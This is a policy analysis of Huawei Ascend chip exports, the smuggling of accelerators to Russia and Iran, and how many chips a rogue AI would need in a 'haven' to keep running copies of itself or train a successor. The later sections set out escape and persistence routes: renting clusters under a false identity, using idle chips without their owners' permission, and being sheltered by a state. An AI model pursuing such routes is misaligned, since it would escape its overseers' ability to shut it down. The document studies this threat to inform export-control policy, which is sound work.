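Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Huawei supplies a very limited number of foreign customers, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of confirmed deliveries. Huawei may have made small sales that no one reported. Xu may also have been counting customers who rent Ascends, or orders that Huawei had not yet filled.

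### Renting chips instead of selling them

The two services that opened in November 2026 let Huawei earn foreign revenue without handing any chips to foreign customers. One is a cluster in Shantou, on China's southern coast, beside a landing station for undersea cables. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts its cost at 1 billion yuan, about $150 million. Foreign users send their data to Shantou, models process it there, and the results go back over the cables.

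This business is called token export, after the small units of text or other data that AI models process. Chinese state media have promoted it. People's Daily Online's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026) describes tokens as a new kind of Chinese export, sold from servers in China to users overseas. If China can sell AI abroad this way, it has less commercial reason to export scarce accelerators.

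Huawei Cloud's Ascend 950 service, which opened to overseas customers on 30 November, gives them more control than buying tokens does. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) describes a computing cluster that can train models for 40 days at a time and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. Customers who train models on a cluster must be able to load their own software and weights, whereas someone who buys tokens usually only gets answers from a model the operator has chosen.

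A rogue AI that bought tokens could get work done by another model but could not run a copy of itself, whereas one that rented a cluster under a false identity might be able to load its own weights. In both cases the operator could cut off its access, and if the chips are in China, so could the Chinese authorities. Overseas sales of Ascend computing could grow quickly in these forms without any accelerators reaching a haven.

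### Why a shortage need not stop exports

Chinese customers want some Ascend chips less than others. In 2025, Huawei proposed to export the less wanted 910Bs and keep the 910Cs at home. The Egyptian bid also allowed for 910Bs in the inference clusters.

The evidence for this pattern is mixed. The 910C that Malaysia was considering is older than the 950, but it was still in demand in China, where it had sold out only weeks earlier. Most of the chips in the Egyptian bid were 950DTs, which Chinese companies were competing to buy. Foreign buyers with other options had also shown little interest in the 910B, though buyers without access to Nvidia chips would have more reason to accept it.

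Beijing could put a foreign customer ahead of Chinese ones for political reasons. The timing in Egypt fits this explanation, since Huawei bid to supply scarce chips there shortly before a presidential visit. Supplying Egypt would also have diverted few chips from Chinese customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a single data centre that would hold more than 100 times as many chips as the 1,408 950DTs intended for the Egyptian training cloud. But this evidence is circumstantial, because Huawei also had commercial reasons to bid, and no published document shows that Beijing told it to put Egypt first.

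Used chips are a third possible source. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of its large 910C systems. 1% of those systems would provide about 3,800 chips, nearly twice the number in the Egyptian bid. Data centres short of electricity or floor space will have a reason to replace these bulky systems once they can get enough newer chips.

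Resale is still mostly a prediction, because owners have little reason to sell while computing is scarce. The 910C systems are also awkward to resell whole, since the new owner would need people who can reassemble and maintain them. Older servers with a few cards each would be easier to resell, and buyers could use them for inference even if Chinese laboratories no longer wanted them for training.

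American policy may delay all three kinds of export. The United States recently restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, expects this to hurt China's AI industry in the short term and speed up development of domestic alternatives. Until those alternatives are available in large numbers, companies that lose access to Nvidia chips overseas will probably compete for the limited supply of Ascend chips, and owners will keep their older ones longer.

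Other Chinese chipmakers could also export accelerators, but there is even less evidence that they do. Lee cites a database with dozens of agreements since 2018 between Chinese technology companies and partners in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. These include cloud services from Alibaba, self-driving research with Baidu and a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company. None of these is described as a sale of accelerators. But Alibaba and Baidu design their own accelerators and could install them in foreign data centres without selling them. Smaller makers might attract less attention than Huawei if they sold a few hundred chips at a time.

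### The comparison with telecom equipment

Huawei has expanded abroad before. Pixel Magazine compares the Egyptian bid to the strategy that took the company from near obscurity to the top of the global network equipment market. Accepting a small or unprofitable first contract can make sense if it leads to years of upgrades and repairs. In Egypt, Huawei moved from basic telecom work to 5G networks and then to AI infrastructure.

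Malaysia has followed a similar progression. In July 2026 its national cybersecurity agency agreed to work with Huawei on cryptographic tools and on AI for defence networks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026). Two months later the government was considering Huawei's accelerators. Officials who already rely on Huawei's engineers may be more willing to trust the company with a data centre. Huawei has relationships like this in many countries where it has never sold an AI chip.

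The comparison with Huawei's telecom exports is weakest on supply. Huawei built most of its telecom business before the United States sanctioned it in 2019, while it could still buy foreign components and use foreign chip factories, so it could make more equipment when it won a bid. A large foreign order for Ascends would compete with Chinese orders for the same HBM and logic dies, so Huawei can't easily follow one sale with hundreds more.

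Huawei is also in a weaker competitive position with accelerators than it was with network equipment, which worked about as well as its rivals' and cost less. Its accelerators are well behind Nvidia's, and customers may have to rewrite software to use them. A low price makes up for some of this, but it didn't lead to a completed sale abroad in 2025.

Telecom operators also need their equipment close to their customers, whereas an AI cluster in Guangdong can serve users in Cairo over a cable. Huawei had to ship hardware to expand its network business abroad, but it can sell AI computing to foreign customers from data centres in China. For these reasons, the telecom precedent is better evidence that Huawei will seek foreign customers than that Ascends will be common in foreign data centres.

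### Which deliveries would settle the dispute

Announcements have been a poor guide so far. The most useful evidence would be a list of Ascend chips that had left China, with each shipment's model, quantity, date, destination and owner. The list would need to separate new chips from used ones, and sales from equipment that Huawei keeps for its own cloud. Customs records could supply part of this, though they might list a complete server but not the accelerators inside it.

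One delivery the size of the Egyptian bid, 2,008 chips, would disprove the strict claim that China has no accelerators to spare. But that is only about 0.13% of Huawei's estimated production for 2026, too few to show that the chips were spreading widely. Repeated shipments of 10,000 or more a year to several countries, while Chinese customers were still waiting, would be much stronger evidence because they would show that Huawei was willing to put foreign buyers first regularly.

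The scarcity case would gain support if the Egyptian and Malaysian projects both went to other suppliers and Huawei completed no foreign sale by the end of 2027. But if the shortage in China had eased by then and Ascends still weren't leaving the country, weak foreign demand or a preference for renting would be a more likely explanation than scarcity.

Small deliveries will be hard to verify from outside. At the density of Huawei's 910C systems, 2,008 chips would fit in about 84 racks, which an ordinary commercial building could hold. Satellite images can reveal the growth of a site like Horinger, but they would probably miss an installation this small. Huawei's overseas revenue figures would not help much either, unless the company reported chip sales separately from computing rentals.

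## How many accelerators a haven would need

The 2,008 Ascend chips in Huawei's Egyptian bid would be a tiny share of world supply, but they could hold about 125 separate copies of a large AI model. A rogue AI in a haven would need enough working chips that nobody hostile to it could switch off, however small China's share of world output.

### Why the absolute number matters

Barnett argues for counting chips instead of shares, on the premise that governments that want to restrain AI development can restrain only the hardware they can find. The hardware is fairly easy to find today, because relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast, and smuggled chips leave few records. A state that expects a ban could also stockpile accelerators beforehand, and some states may refuse to let inspectors count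 the chips in their military data centres.

Building more tracked chips elsewhere doesn't reduce a haven's computing power. If the United States doubled its own computing power, the haven's share of the world total would fall, but the haven would still have the same number of chips.

The next premise is that even an honest government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a model, because developers train a model on many chips at once and save copies along the way. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch the machines that could run it as well as the much larger clusters that could train another. Barnett thinks such a model would very likely run on a cluster too small to fall under monitoring rules. Governments might recover chips from a few hidden facilities if they had the political will, but they might never recover chips that had spread widely.

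The argument is weakest on how many chips would be enough. Barnett gives the example of enough untracked hardware for a large training run, but a rogue AI needs far less to keep itself running. Barnett also concedes that nobody knows how much proliferation would be too much.

Barnett's plan builds on a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Ascend chips have a lot of memory for their processing power, so the limit would allow Chinese clusters more memory than Nvidia ones. Thirty Ascend 950PRs count as about 15 H100-equivalents but have 3.8 terabytes (TB) of memory, while sixteen H100s have about 1.3 TB. An unmonitored Ascend cluster could therefore run a much larger model than an Nvidia cluster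 with the same rating. One possible remedy is a limit on memory, which Barnett mentions as a way to deal with developers who train a model across many small clusters.

### What 1% of Huawei's output could run

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 TB. The 910C and the 950PR each have 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the weights would fill eight of either chip (1,024 GB). The model also needs memory for its KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. Sixteen chips would leave about half of their memory free for the cache.

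One percent of Huawei's estimated 2026 output is 15,000 chips, or about 8,800 H100-equivalents. This is less than 0.1% of the world's stock, but it could run about 940 copies of the model at sixteen chips per copy.

Some capable models need fewer accelerators. According to SGLang, an open-source project that makes software for running language models, a compressed version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 takes up 536 GB and runs on a single Ascend server with eight cards. The newest models need more because they are larger. In July, Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) put Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 3 trillion, according to 刘 (2026), in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that anyone has been able to download it since November.

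Barnett's figure of 1 TB for the largest open models is already out of date, but a model three times as large only halves the number of copies that 15,000 chips could run. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 1.5 TB, which still fits on sixteen 128 GB chips with about 550 GB to spare. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 3 TB and needs at least 24 chips. In groups of 32, the 15,000 chips would run about 470 copies.

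### How many tasks a group could handle

One copy of a model can work on many tasks at once because the tasks all share the same weights. Each task adds its own KV cache, so the number of tasks a copy can handle at once depends largely on how much text each one involves.

The best published figures for a model of about the right size come from Nvidia hardware. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes tests of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them stored at half a byte each, on sixteen Nvidia H20s. Each H20 has less than a third of the Ascend 950's arithmetic performance, but its 141 GB of memory and bandwidth of about 4.8 TB a second are close to the larger 950DT's 144 GB and 4 TB a second. The H20 is therefore a fair stand-in for a 950DT used mainly to generate text.

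The sixteen H20s handled 512 requests at once with 64,000 tokens of text per request, and generated about 22 tokens a second for each request. They handled 128 requests at 256,000 tokens each, and 32 at a million. Other machines processed the incoming text, so sixteen H20s working alone would handle fewer requests.

Tests on Ascend hardware gave lower figures for long texts. SGLang's *Kimi-K2.6* reports that sixteen cards handled 32 requests of 64,000 tokens each, at about 10 tokens a second. Eight cards handled 192 requests of 3,500 tokens each, at about 20 tokens a second. The gap between 512 and 32 requests is weak evidence about the chips, because the Ascend cards also had to process the incoming text and DeepSeek designed V4 to need a much smaller KV cache.

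Smaller models allow more simultaneous requests. SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* lists 800 at once, each of 8,000 tokens, on sixteen Ascend cards. The table applies each result to 940 groups.

| Model and chips | Tokens of input per request | Requests per sixteen chips | Requests across 940 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nvidia H20 | 64,000 | 512 | 480,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nvidia H20 | 256,000 | 128 | 120,000 |
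| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nvidia H20 | 1,000,000 | 32 | 30,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, Ascend | 64,000 | 32 | 30,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, Ascend | 3,500 | 384 | 360,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Ascend | 8,000 | 800 | 750,000 |

Large, well-connected systems can serve even more requests per chip. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, 2025) reports a peak of 2,400 tokens a second per 910C, at about 20 tokens a second for each request. That is about 120 simultaneous requests per chip, nearly four times the best V4-Pro result in the table. A haven with scattered servers probably could not match this.

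Even the lowest figure, 30,000 requests, is a lot of work. At ten tokens a second, each request produces roughly 450 English words a minute, several times faster than most people type. But 30,000 requests to a mediocre model may achieve less than a few hundred to an excellent one.

### Persisting, growing and building a successor

A rogue AI that only wanted to persist would need one group of chips, plus a second somewhere else in case it lost the first. A smaller model would need fewer chips. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, part of the documentation for an open-source program, describes running the model of that name on four 950DTs. Older chips would also work, and Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)* describes running the same model on sixteen 910Bs with 64 GB each.

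At this scale, Chinese exports may not make much difference. Nvidia chips already reach Russia, and a few dozen would be enough. If a haven already has that many, keeping Ascends out would not stop a rogue AI from persisting there.

Growth depends more on supply than persistence does. A rogue AI that earned money, broke into other systems or tried to influence people could do more with each extra group, and 940 groups would give it far more capacity than two. Persistence alone may be fairly harmless. Barnett notes that some AI systems might copy themselves widely while still being far from able to cause large-scale harm.

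Building a more capable successor from scratch would take much more hardware. Barnett's range for training a frontier model runs from 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators. If a run used 100,000 H100s for three months, the same run would take almost three years on 8,800 H100-equivalents. The 1% shipment would nearly match the lower figure of 10,000 if those accelerators were H100s, but leading laboratories now use chips several times as powerful.

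Training also requires thousands of chips to work in step, whereas the 940 groups could run separate copies in different cities without exchanging any data. Epoch AI points out that communication takes up more time as a cluster grows, and chips sit idle while they wait for data. In Huawei's largest systems, data travelling between distant chips also passes through shared links that can become congested.

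The draft treaty sets its training limits well below today's frontier. It would ban runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 30% of that capacity, 8,800 H100-equivalents would reach the higher limit in under five days. A single group of sixteen average Ascends would need about 11 years. A large shipment kept in one place could therefore exceed the treaty's limits long before it could train a model that matches the best ones.

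A rogue AI might not have to train a model from scratch. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 further training, and an AI in a haven could try to improve an open-weight model in the same way. Better methods would also reduce the hardware it needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years. At the fastest, it would take fewer than 30. The number of chips a haven would need therefore depends heavily on the rate of improvement, which researchers have not measured precisely.

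Barnett adds that an AI able to do AI research could speed up this progress using inference alone. It would still need some hardware to test its ideas, which is another reason 15,000 chips in a haven would be more dangerous than 32.

### What the raw count leaves out

Importing 15,000 chips would not by itself give a haven 940 working groups, because loose cards also need servers, fast links and engineers who know CANN, Huawei's software. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind Nvidia's equivalent, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Ascends shows the problems this can cause.

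Inference has gone much better. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that only Huawei's and Nvidia's software properly supported DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release. DeepSeek has served part of its traffic on Huawei hardware since that day. When DeepSeek released its previous major models a year earlier, only Nvidia's software worked immediately.

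In December 2026, DeepSeek provided stronger evidence, enough to show that Huawei's Ascend chips can run a useful model for paying customers. The company said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. Half received the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

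A haven would not necessarily get the same speed. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input was already in DeepSeek's cache, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens for an average request. Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026) adds that Huawei gave DeepSeek extensive technical support and that the two companies built a dedicated system of 128 linked cards.

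DeepSeek published the core of its inference code for anyone to use, but not its full caching and load-balancing systems. A haven's engineers would have to build their own or accept slower service. Still, the release spares them much of the hardest work. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, writes that adapting models to Ascends used to take a long time and bring slow returns.

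Memory bandwidth limits some groups of chips more than others. If the chips have to read all 1 TB of a model's weights for each step of generating text, sixteen 950PRs could manage at most about 25 steps a second, while sixteen 950DTs could manage about 64. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is 950PRs, and a haven that received only those would generate text slowly. In a shipment with the same mix as Huawei's total output, the faster chips would make up for this. The shipment's combined bandwidth would equal that of about 11,500 H100s, even though it counts as only 8,800 H100-equivalents.

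Electricity and cooling limit large clusters much more than small ones. Shan and colleagues estimate that an Nvidia B200 draws about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's overhead. If Ascends drew the same amount, sixteen of them would need about 35 kilowatts, roughly as much as 30 American homes, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. All 15,000 would need about 33 megawatts, which requires a large data centre or many smaller sites.

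Spare parts matter more with time. If one card in ten failed each year and nobody could replace it, about 8,900 of the 15,000 would still work after five years, enough for about 550 groups. Even if missing parts, bad software and poor maintenance put nine-tenths of the original cards out of use, 94 groups would remain. A rogue AI could survive on that many, though the losses would badly hurt any attempt to grow.

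### From a country's chips to a rogue AI's chips

All of these figures assume that a rogue AI has every chip in the country. In practice, the chips would belong to ministries, companies and universities that bought them for their own work. If a rogue AI could use 1% of the 15,000, it would have 150 chips, enough for nine groups of sixteen. Those groups could handle between about 290 and 4,600 simultaneous requests, based on the table's figures for large models working with 64,000 tokens. That would be enough for the AI to keep running, but not to train a frontier model.

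A government or company could shelter the AI deliberately, perhaps because it found the AI useful or did not believe foreign warnings. This would give the AI the most hardware and the best maintenance, because the hardware's owners would be helping. It would also leave the AI dependent on people who could change their minds. If those people really controlled what the AI did, it would be a state or corporate weapon rather than a rogue AI, although it could escape their control later.

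To rent chips, a rogue AI would need money and an identity the owner accepts, but not the owner's sympathy. The owner may never know who the customer is, but knows there is one and can end the contract. The AI would also have to outbid other customers. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) reports that each Ascend card earns DeepSeek 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, sixteen cards would bring in about $6,500 a day. Renting them would probably cost less, because the figure is revenue from a finished service, but an owner who could earn that much would not rent them out cheaply.

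Using chips without permission costs the AI nothing, but it is probably the least stable arrangement. An owner who loses the use of sixteen busy cards loses thousands of dollars a day and has a strong reason to find out why. At DeepSeek's rate, a $20,000 Ascend would pay for itself in about seven weeks, so a company would monitor it. Unauthorized use is more likely to go unnoticed in a cluster that its owner barely uses, such as one that a ministry bought for prestige and lacks the staff to run.

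Scarcity therefore gives some protection even after chips have left China. While accelerators are expensive and customers are waiting for them, owners will keep their chips busy and notice missing capacity. If supply catches up with demand around 2029, as Huawei's Eric Xu expects, a haven could have more chips and more idle ones.

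## Whether Russia, Iran and other sanctioned states can get Chinese accelerators

Russia has asked for Chinese accelerators more openly than any other sanctioned country. In May 2026 German Gref, chief executive of Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, told state television that he hoped to run the bank's AI model, GigaChat, on Chinese chips. President Vladimir Putin was visiting Beijing at the time, as Bryanski of Reuters reported. Gref did not name a chip or supplier, but Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* described Huawei's Ascend 950 family as the most likely candidate.

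Sberbank joined a long queue for 950PRs, in which ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth, more than seven times what all Russian buyers spent on accelerators in 2025. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of eight months from starting a wafer to finishing a processor, so even if an order had gone straight into production in May, the chips would not have been ready before early 2027.

Sberbank was still short of computing power in the autumn. At the bank's technology conference in September, Gref said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the gap would last. According to the radio station Govorit Moskva, he explained that the winners in AI are now those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of hardware. On 9 October Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, told the state news service Vesti that Russia was six months behind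 China and about twelve behind the best American models, and named access to advanced chips as the main cause. These statements suggest that no large delivery of Chinese chips had arrived by then.

Executives whose models lag have a reason to blame their suppliers. But the head of AI development at Yandex, a Russian technology company that competes with Sberbank, took the same view in September and expected unequal access to computing power to leave Russia further behind, according to BFM.ru. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, was less worried, and told Sberbank's conference that how people use a model matters much more than making it bigger. The Kremlin may therefore want Chinese chips less urgently than the companies do, and the companies would need its help to get them.

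### Signs of Chinese accelerators in Russia

Some Chinese accelerators are probably in Russia already. Tom's Hardware describes Sberbank's existing hardware as a mix of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian products, but gives no models or quantities. In August 2026 Rubytech, a Russian company that builds integrated computer systems, finished testing Russian LLMs on Chinese GPUs, according to CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026).

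Neither item is evidence of a large cluster. A software test needs only a few cards, and a company can run it on rented machines in China. As of August, no one had publicly confirmed an Ascend export to any country. Russia may have other Chinese accelerators, or Ascends bought in small lots through resellers.

Russian suppliers are preparing for more Chinese accelerators. Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reported in August that integrated systems with Chinese GPUs could go on sale in Russia in 2027, though people in the industry did not expect them to replace Nvidia on a large scale yet. In November the Russian technology site CNews published a comparison of Chinese accelerators, *Россия ищет замену Nvidia*, for readers it described as suffering from a "microchip famine".

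The Russian government may also make it easier to use foreign chips. On 12 October a government subcommittee's working group on AI infrastructure proposed allowing foreign accelerators in the trusted systems that run government databases and critical infrastructure, because Russia makes none of its own. The digital ministry replied that every relevant agency would have to agree and that the systems would still have to meet security requirements, according to CNews. If the proposal passes, state bodies could legally buy Ascends, which they would keep in some of the buildings least open to foreign inspectors.

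### What Russia already buys

Russian buyers spent 62.7 billion rubles on GPU-based AI accelerators in 2025, about 20% more than the year before. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own* cites these figures from the Russian analysts TAdviser. The total is about $743 million at the central bank's late September 2026 rate of 84.41 rubles to the dollar, published by BFM.ru.

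Nvidia products made up about 84% of the cards sold that year, so China's share was at most about 16%. Some of the remaining cards may have come from other American makers.

The unit count exaggerates how much advanced computing Russia bought. The most popular model was the RTX 4060, a gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights of a one-terabyte model would alone take 125 of these cards, and the links between them would be far too slow to run it well. Russia's large data centre chips matter much more to a rogue AI, and TAdviser's headline figures do not show how many there are.

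Nvidia's chips reach Russia through resellers in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India, at a premium. WireScreen, an American company that researches Chinese businesses, documents part of this trade in *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. It found several Chinese firms offering restricted Nvidia chips to Russian customers on Telegram. One of them, Runli Tech of Foshan, has posted dozens of such advertisements since November 2025. On 12 October 2026 it offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, to be shipped from Malaysia to Russia through Hong Kong.

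At eight chips per server, that is 640 B300s. Each has roughly two and a half times the arithmetic performance of an H100, so together they would equal about 1,600 H100s, compared with about 1,000 for Huawei's whole bid in Egypt.

A much smaller offer from the same day may matter more for a haven. Runli advertised two Lenovo servers, each with eight Nvidia H200s and 1.128 terabytes of accelerator memory. Together they could hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models, with about 750 gigabytes left for the text it was working on. Runli also offered to arrange delivery, customs clearance and a full set of documents. A single ordinary sale could therefore supply all the hardware a rogue AI would need to keep one copy of itself running in Russia.

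Resellers may advertise goods they don't have and hope to find them after a customer pays. But WireScreen found trade records of Runli shipping semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years. This makes the offers more credible, although those shipments may not have included restricted accelerators.

The trade also seems to be shrinking. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026), a company news item from late November, reports, citing figures from a firm called Kodik, that grey imports of GPU servers fell sharply from the thousands. American licensing rules issued that month for shipments to Malaysia and several other countries will probably make the trade even harder. Runli warned customers on 19 November that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed a legal re-export.

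But a very large stock of chips lies on the same route. Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s were idle in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not let them into mainland China, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). Hong Kong is also a known centre for smuggling chips to Russia. There is no evidence that any of these H200s have gone there, and their owners may wait for Beijing to let the chips in. Still, if the stock were 200,000 chips and one in a thousand reached Russia, those 200 would run about a dozen copies of a large model.

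### What Russia's money could buy from Huawei

Ascends have become much more expensive since Gref spoke. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, up 20% to 50% in two months, according to Reuters. Comparisons earlier in the year had assumed a price of $20,000. Russia's entire 2025 spending would have bought about 37,000 of the chips at that price, but would buy only about 20,000 at the new one.

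Older and simpler Ascends cost less. The table uses the Chinese prices that Reuters reported and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's production.

| Chip | Price in September 2026 | Chips for $743 million | Share of Huawei's 2026 output of that chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | $37,300 | 20,000 | 6% |
| 910C | $16,400 | 45,000 | 11% |
| 950PR | $11,900 | 62,000 | 8% |

These numbers are too high for any likely purchase. They leave out the cost of servers, networks and buildings, and would hold only if Russians stopped buying everything else. A sanctioned buyer would also have to pay intermediaries. If this raised the price by half, the same money would buy a third fewer chips.

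Even a tenth of Russia's 2025 spending would pay for a large purchase by the standards of a haven. It would buy about 2,000 950DTs, as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt, or 6,200 950PRs. At sixteen chips per copy, the 950PRs could run nearly 390 copies of a one-terabyte model. They would be less than 1% of the 950PRs that Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

The 950PR would also suit Russia because its memory is cheaper. At 2025 prices, an H100 cost roughly $390 per gigabyte of memory, while a 950PR costs about $93 per gigabyte in China. The 950PR's memory is slower, but a buyer on a limited budget who mainly wants to fit large models would get about four times as much memory for the same money.

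Electricity would not prevent a purchase of this size. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* puts the grid capacity of Russian data centres at about 2.6 gigawatts in April 2024. Even if each Ascend drew as much power as an Nvidia B200, 6,200 of them would need only 13 megawatts, or 0.5% of that capacity. Land for large data centres is harder to find. Russian banks complained in 2024 that the search could take three years for a 60-megawatt data centre around Moscow or St Petersburg. At the same power draw, all 62,000 950PRs in the table would need more than two data centres of that size.

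Russia also has engineers who could use the chips. T-Bank, a private Russian bank, built its language models on Alibaba's open Qwen models, which it says saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. Sberbank's and Yandex's models are reportedly based on Chinese ones too. Experience adapting Chinese models would help engineers use Huawei's Ascend chips, because Chinese developers increasingly prepare their models for Ascends before release. The engineers would still have to learn Huawei's software, which Russian companies have used much less than Nvidia's.

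### Whether Chinese chips would add to Russia's supply

In a single year, an Ascend might replace an Nvidia card rather than add to Russia's supply. Russian companies have limited budgets, and what they spend on Huawei chips they cannot spend on Nvidia cards from a reseller in Hong Kong. If grey imports are falling as fast as Kodik's figures suggest, Chinese chips could do no more than offset the decline, and Russia's annual purchases might not grow at all.

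The number of working accelerators in Russia would still grow, because the Nvidia cards that Russian companies bought in 2024 and 2025 will keep running for years and each Ascend adds to them. This accumulated stock is what matters to a rogue AI. Chinese sales would make it larger than it could become if the Nvidia trade ended and nothing replaced it.

Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, a Washington research organisation that studies illicit networks, expects the Chinese share to rise, mainly because of cost. He told Tom's Hardware in mid-2026 that Russia's arms industry can still afford Western chips for individual weapons but its civilian technology companies cannot, so China is their cheapest way to expand. Huawei then raised its prices in September. The 950PR is still cheap compared with a smuggled H200, but the cost argument is weaker for the 950DT.

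Chinese supply could also be steadier. A Russian company that buys Nvidia servers through intermediaries gets no warranty, and the next shipment may never come. The Russia Program describes grey imports as workable but unstable, and says the resulting systems are more expensive and less reliable than those elsewhere. It concludes that Russian companies can adapt existing models on small clusters but can't train large ones from scratch. Several thousand matching chips from one supplier, with engineers and spare parts, would do more to help them train large models than the same number of chips from scattered resellers.

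Huawei's Ascend chips would matter most to a rogue AI that was trying to grow. They would matter even more if American enforcement closed the routes through Malaysia and Hong Kong, because Huawei would then be the main source of new chips.

### Whether Chinese companies would sell to Russia

Chinese chip factories have refused some Russian business. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making processors for two Russian designers, MCST and Baikal Electronics, and more than 300,000 finished or half-finished Baikal chips never left Taiwan. The Russian government looked into moving production to SMIC and Hua Hong in China. According to The Russia Program, both were unwilling because they feared American secondary sanctions.

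Huawei was cautious too. Russian newspapers reported in late 2022 that it was closing the division that sold servers and network equipment to Russian companies. SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, so a large official sale to Sberbank could expose both companies.

Refusing to manufacture Russian designs is different from refusing to sell finished chips, because a factory that makes Baikal processors has a Russian customer for years, while a company that sells standard products to a distributor may never deal with a Russian customer. China already supplies 88% of Russia's advanced chips by value, according to one estimate that WireScreen cites, so fear of sanctions has not stopped Chinese companies in general from selling to Russia.

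Tramplin Electronics, a new Siberian company, announced a Russian line of server processors called Irtysh. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua found that their specifications and packaging exactly matched those of the LS3C6000, a processor from the Chinese designer Loongson, and concluded that they were Chinese chips with Russian labels. These are ordinary processors and could not run a large model at a useful speed. But a Russian company could relabel Chinese accelerators in the same way, which would make them harder for outside investigators to count and allow a Chinese maker to deny having sold any.

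European sanctions against Chinese suppliers have proved hard to sustain when European industry needs their goods. In the spring of 2026, the European Union sanctioned Yangzhou Yangjie, a Chinese maker of simple chips, over its dealings with Russia. About a month later, the European Commission proposed a nine-month exemption because European car makers were close to running out of parts. Tom's Hardware expects Beijing and Moscow to have noticed the proposal. Huawei could not count on the same treatment for its accelerators, because hardly anyone in Europe depends on them.

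Smaller Chinese makers have less foreign business to lose and might be more willing to sell, but they currently have few chips to spare. Iluvatar CoreX, for example, doubled its deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 GPUs in 2026 and gave up chips it had reserved for its own use, according to Reuters. Beijing may also object to such sales. The Chinese commerce ministry was tightening controls on technology exports in October, and Vedomosti asked whether China would share AI technology with Russia at all.

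### Iran

Iran's accelerators are much harder to count than Russia's, because Iran has no public market estimate like TAdviser's. The best recent evidence concerns computing done in China. *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026) reports that a Chinese satellite company used 16 Nvidia A800s to train an AI system to recognise military targets, then sold Iran a satellite. Iran used the satellite to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. *Nvidia chips linked to Iranian satellite intelligence targeting US forces* (Israel National News, 2026) credits the story to CNBC and adds that Nvidia says it complied with export rules.

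At least one Chinese company was therefore willing to sell Iran equipment with an obvious military use. The case is weaker evidence about accelerators, because no chips went to Iran. It also suggests that Iran might not need many. Its armed forces benefited from AI by buying a finished product and could get more AI through Chinese cloud services, but a rogue AI would still need its own chips.

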